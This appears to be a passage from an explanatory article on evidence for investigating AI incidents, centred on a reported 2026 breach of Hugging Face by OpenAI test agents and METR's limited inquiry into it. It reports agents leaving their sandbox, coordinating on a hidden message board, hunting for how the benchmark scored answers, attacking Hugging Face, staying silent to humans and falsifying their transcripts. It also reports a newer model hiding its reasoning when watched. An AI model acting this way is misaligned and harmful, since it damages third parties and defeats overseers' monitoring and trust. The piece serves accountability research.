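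Dehghantanha and Homayoun made up the answer as well as the incident, so the example illustrates their argument but doesn't test it. They warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are often approximate in large models and hard for others to repeat.

The provider in this example also has a conflict of interest, because it holds the best evidence and its own training data was at fault. If it blamed the firm's document, the firm could reply that the document alone didn't reproduce the behaviour, but neither the firm nor the regulator could show what had caused it.

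### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the shortest-lived evidence first, such as the contents of a machine's memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems. These are six of their nine types of evidence, starting with the one that disappears fastest.

| Evidence | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|
| Activations in the processor's memory | Until the computer overwrites them, sometimes within a single request |
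| The full text the model received, including hidden prompts and retrieved documents | Until the request ends, unless someone logs it |
| Logs of requests and answers | As long as the company keeps them, if it made any |
| The documents the assistant searched | Until someone edits them |
| Weights | As long as the provider keeps that version |
| Training data and records of training | Longest of all |

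The evidence at the bottom often explains the cause best, but it usually stays with the provider, so the people who first notice the harm are among the least likely to have that evidence.

Activations disappear fastest, but investigators who have the weights and the complete text that the model received can run the text through the model again and recalculate the activations, apart from small rounding differences. This is a good reason to preserve both the weights and the text after an incident.

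Companies can't create missing logs after an incident. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, which should give investigators more evidence once the requirement applies.

### Why an updated model can't settle the question

The regulator in the example has saved the assistant's answers and recorded the model's reported version, but later learns that the provider has updated the model. Suppose the original recommended the fraudulent product in 1% of conversations. The regulator runs 300 similar conversations with the updated model, and none recommends the product. It can be about 95% confident that the current rate is below 1%, but it can't infer the rate before the update from this test.

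Even an unchanged model may not repeat what it did, because it chooses tokens partly at random and the documents it searches may have changed. To test properly whether the incident recurs, an investigator needs the same version of the model with the same settings, prompts and documents.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an observed behaviour to the exact system that produced it. The signed hardware reports described earlier could supply part of this record, but only if the provider set them up before the incident.

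### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. The company ran tens of thousands of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. It had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and most seem to have hoped to learn how the test scored their answers.

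According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and announced the connection on 21 July.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, which METR calls HPIM (highly persistent internal model). Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers.

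OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised server offline and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

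OpenAI locked down HPIM's weights by 23 July and later moved them to restricted storage, so this evidence still exists but is inaccessible.

It is less clear what other evidence survives. OpenAI told METR that it had switched to a fresh server on 6 July, which erased the messages on an earlier board. It says it preserved the old server's storage, so a copy may survive, but METR saw only one transcript from before the switch. After the breach, OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised. Reinstalling is a normal way to contain an attack, but it destroys anything on the machines that nobody has copied.

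Some agents also falsified their own records. At least 96 of the transcripts METR reviewed, or about 7%, show a command returning a result it didn't produce. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, though it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

### The terms of METR's inquiry

OpenAI brought in three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits.

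The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR saw date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the message boards that agents had used since May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation.

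The researchers read the agents' messages and their transcripts, which included the models' full written reasoning. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves but could ask for more data, and they received much more on later visits.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
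| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% |

To check that the final set of transcripts was nearly complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for their authors. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. With one failure in 100, METR could be 95% confident that at least 95% of the messages had an author in its transcripts. The transcripts covered a smaller share of activity because many had gaps.

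The researchers could query GPT-5.6 Sol but not HPIM, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. They relied on Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, even though it was one of the models under investigation. METR reports that Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

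METR was free to describe the scope and general terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained and used HPIM. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the cuts the report mentions.

### What the logs could answer

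METR answered all seven questions mainly from messages and transcripts. Other questions about the incident would have needed different evidence.

| Question | Evidence needed | Did METR have it? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and when? | Messages and transcripts | Yes, for 7 to 13 July |
| What reasons did they write down? | Transcripts with full reasoning | Yes |
| Would they have behaved this way if every task had been solvable? | New runs of the model | No |
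| Would they have done something worse in another situation? | New runs of the model | No |
| Did their training cause the behaviour? | Training records and earlier versions of the model | No |
| Had similar things happened before? | Logs from other tests | No |
| Did staff mishandle the warnings? | Alerts, internal messages and interviews | No |

Logs can only partly answer the question about solvable tasks. METR observed that agents with impossible tasks tended to search widely for ways to cheat, and this led them to the message board. That is good evidence that the benchmark contributed, but to measure how much, someone would have to run the same model on a version with only solvable tasks.

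Such a test would need only black-box access, so OpenAI would not have to share the weights. But it would be hard to set up. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the main message board, and they influenced one another, so a single agent running alone would probably not reproduce the incident. The investigators would have to recreate the shared server and launch many agents at once, with much stronger isolation than the first time.

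Answering questions about training might require the weights. OpenAI says it trained HPIM to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and that some of this training took place while agents were already using an unauthorised message board. The model may have learned to use the board during that training. An investigator could test this by comparing versions saved before and after the board appeared, if OpenAI still has them. Querying both versions might reveal a difference in behaviour, and comparing their activations might help to explain it.

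White-box access would also help investigators check the models' written reasoning. The transcripts show that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task and that none alerted a human. With the weights, investigators could use activation patching to test whether the reasons an agent wrote down determined its actions.

Before the inquiry, METR called for investigations into the "motives" behind such behaviour and how training and deployment produce them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' reasoning but excluded how training gave rise to it.

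### Letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit

Goyal and colleagues say the breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation.

On 4 August, attorneys general from fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve everything that might be relevant to the breach (State attorneys general, 2026). The request also covered earlier intrusions, monitoring systems and employees' concerns, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

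Members of the U.S. House of Representatives complained on 10 August that OpenAI hadn't released the relevant logs. OpenAI replied by referring them to published reports, including METR's. Casar (2026), a member of the House, called this reply insufficient and described METR's work as six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators". He also wrote that OpenAI had let its tests continue after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. This is accurate for June, but OpenAI paused some tests for about two days in July.

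Two senators followed on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had withheld any information from METR and Redwood, and why it had limited the period they could study. He also asked about nearly 20,000 messages that researchers had found on an abandoned German website, apparently posted by OpenAI's agents over several weeks.

Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He also wanted internal communications and the reasons for executives' decisions, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

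A company doesn't have to answer a letter from a member of Congress, but a court can enforce a subpoena. In their letters, Blumenthal and Casar (2 September) ask mainly about logs, other incidents and what OpenAI knew, and neither asks for the model's weights.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the case reaches discovery, the most useful evidence on that point may be the warnings from May to July and what staff wrote about them. California could also seek the logs that METR's agreement excluded and the storage that OpenAI says it preserved.

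The state would find it harder to justify a request for the weights. It could argue that a simple test of HPIM would have revealed the danger in advance, and ask for an expert to run that test on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI might object that running the model again is dangerous, and that the result would show what the model can do but not what the company knew in July.

### OpenAI's account and its critics

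OpenAI told CyberScoop that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. It also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers as well, so its work doesn't replace an independent inquiry.

METR praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders early, answering questions openly and sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts. It called the exercise an excellent precedent.

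Commenters on the forum version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, were more critical, objecting to the small team, the narrow questions and the lack of access to HPIM. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite METR again. Others replied that OpenAI had let the researchers return twice, and that a limited outside inquiry was much better than the company's account alone.

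METR's own report supports the concern about independence. The researchers knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they say this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about being invited back.

### Were the weights the missing evidence?

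For the questions METR was allowed to ask, logs and time mattered more than weights. METR had no access to HPIM on any of its visits, yet its findings improved greatly. In its first draft, it said it couldn't draw confident conclusions. It didn't discover until the third visit, when it had nearly complete records, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. The three researchers had to delegate most of their reading to an AI, so they would have had little time to study billions of weights as well.

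Access to the model would have mattered much more for the questions that the agreement excluded, especially how the behaviour arose. OpenAI helped to decide which questions the researchers could pursue, so the lack of independence limited the investigation before the lack of access did. If the researchers had controlled the questions, they would probably have needed logs from May onwards first, then new runs of HPIM under strict isolation, and only then its weights.

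This order could change if models write down less of their reasoning. According to Blumenthal's letter, OpenAI described its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable" and reported signs that it hid its reasoning when it detected that it was being watched. Transcripts would still show what such a model did, but investigators might need its weights to find out why.
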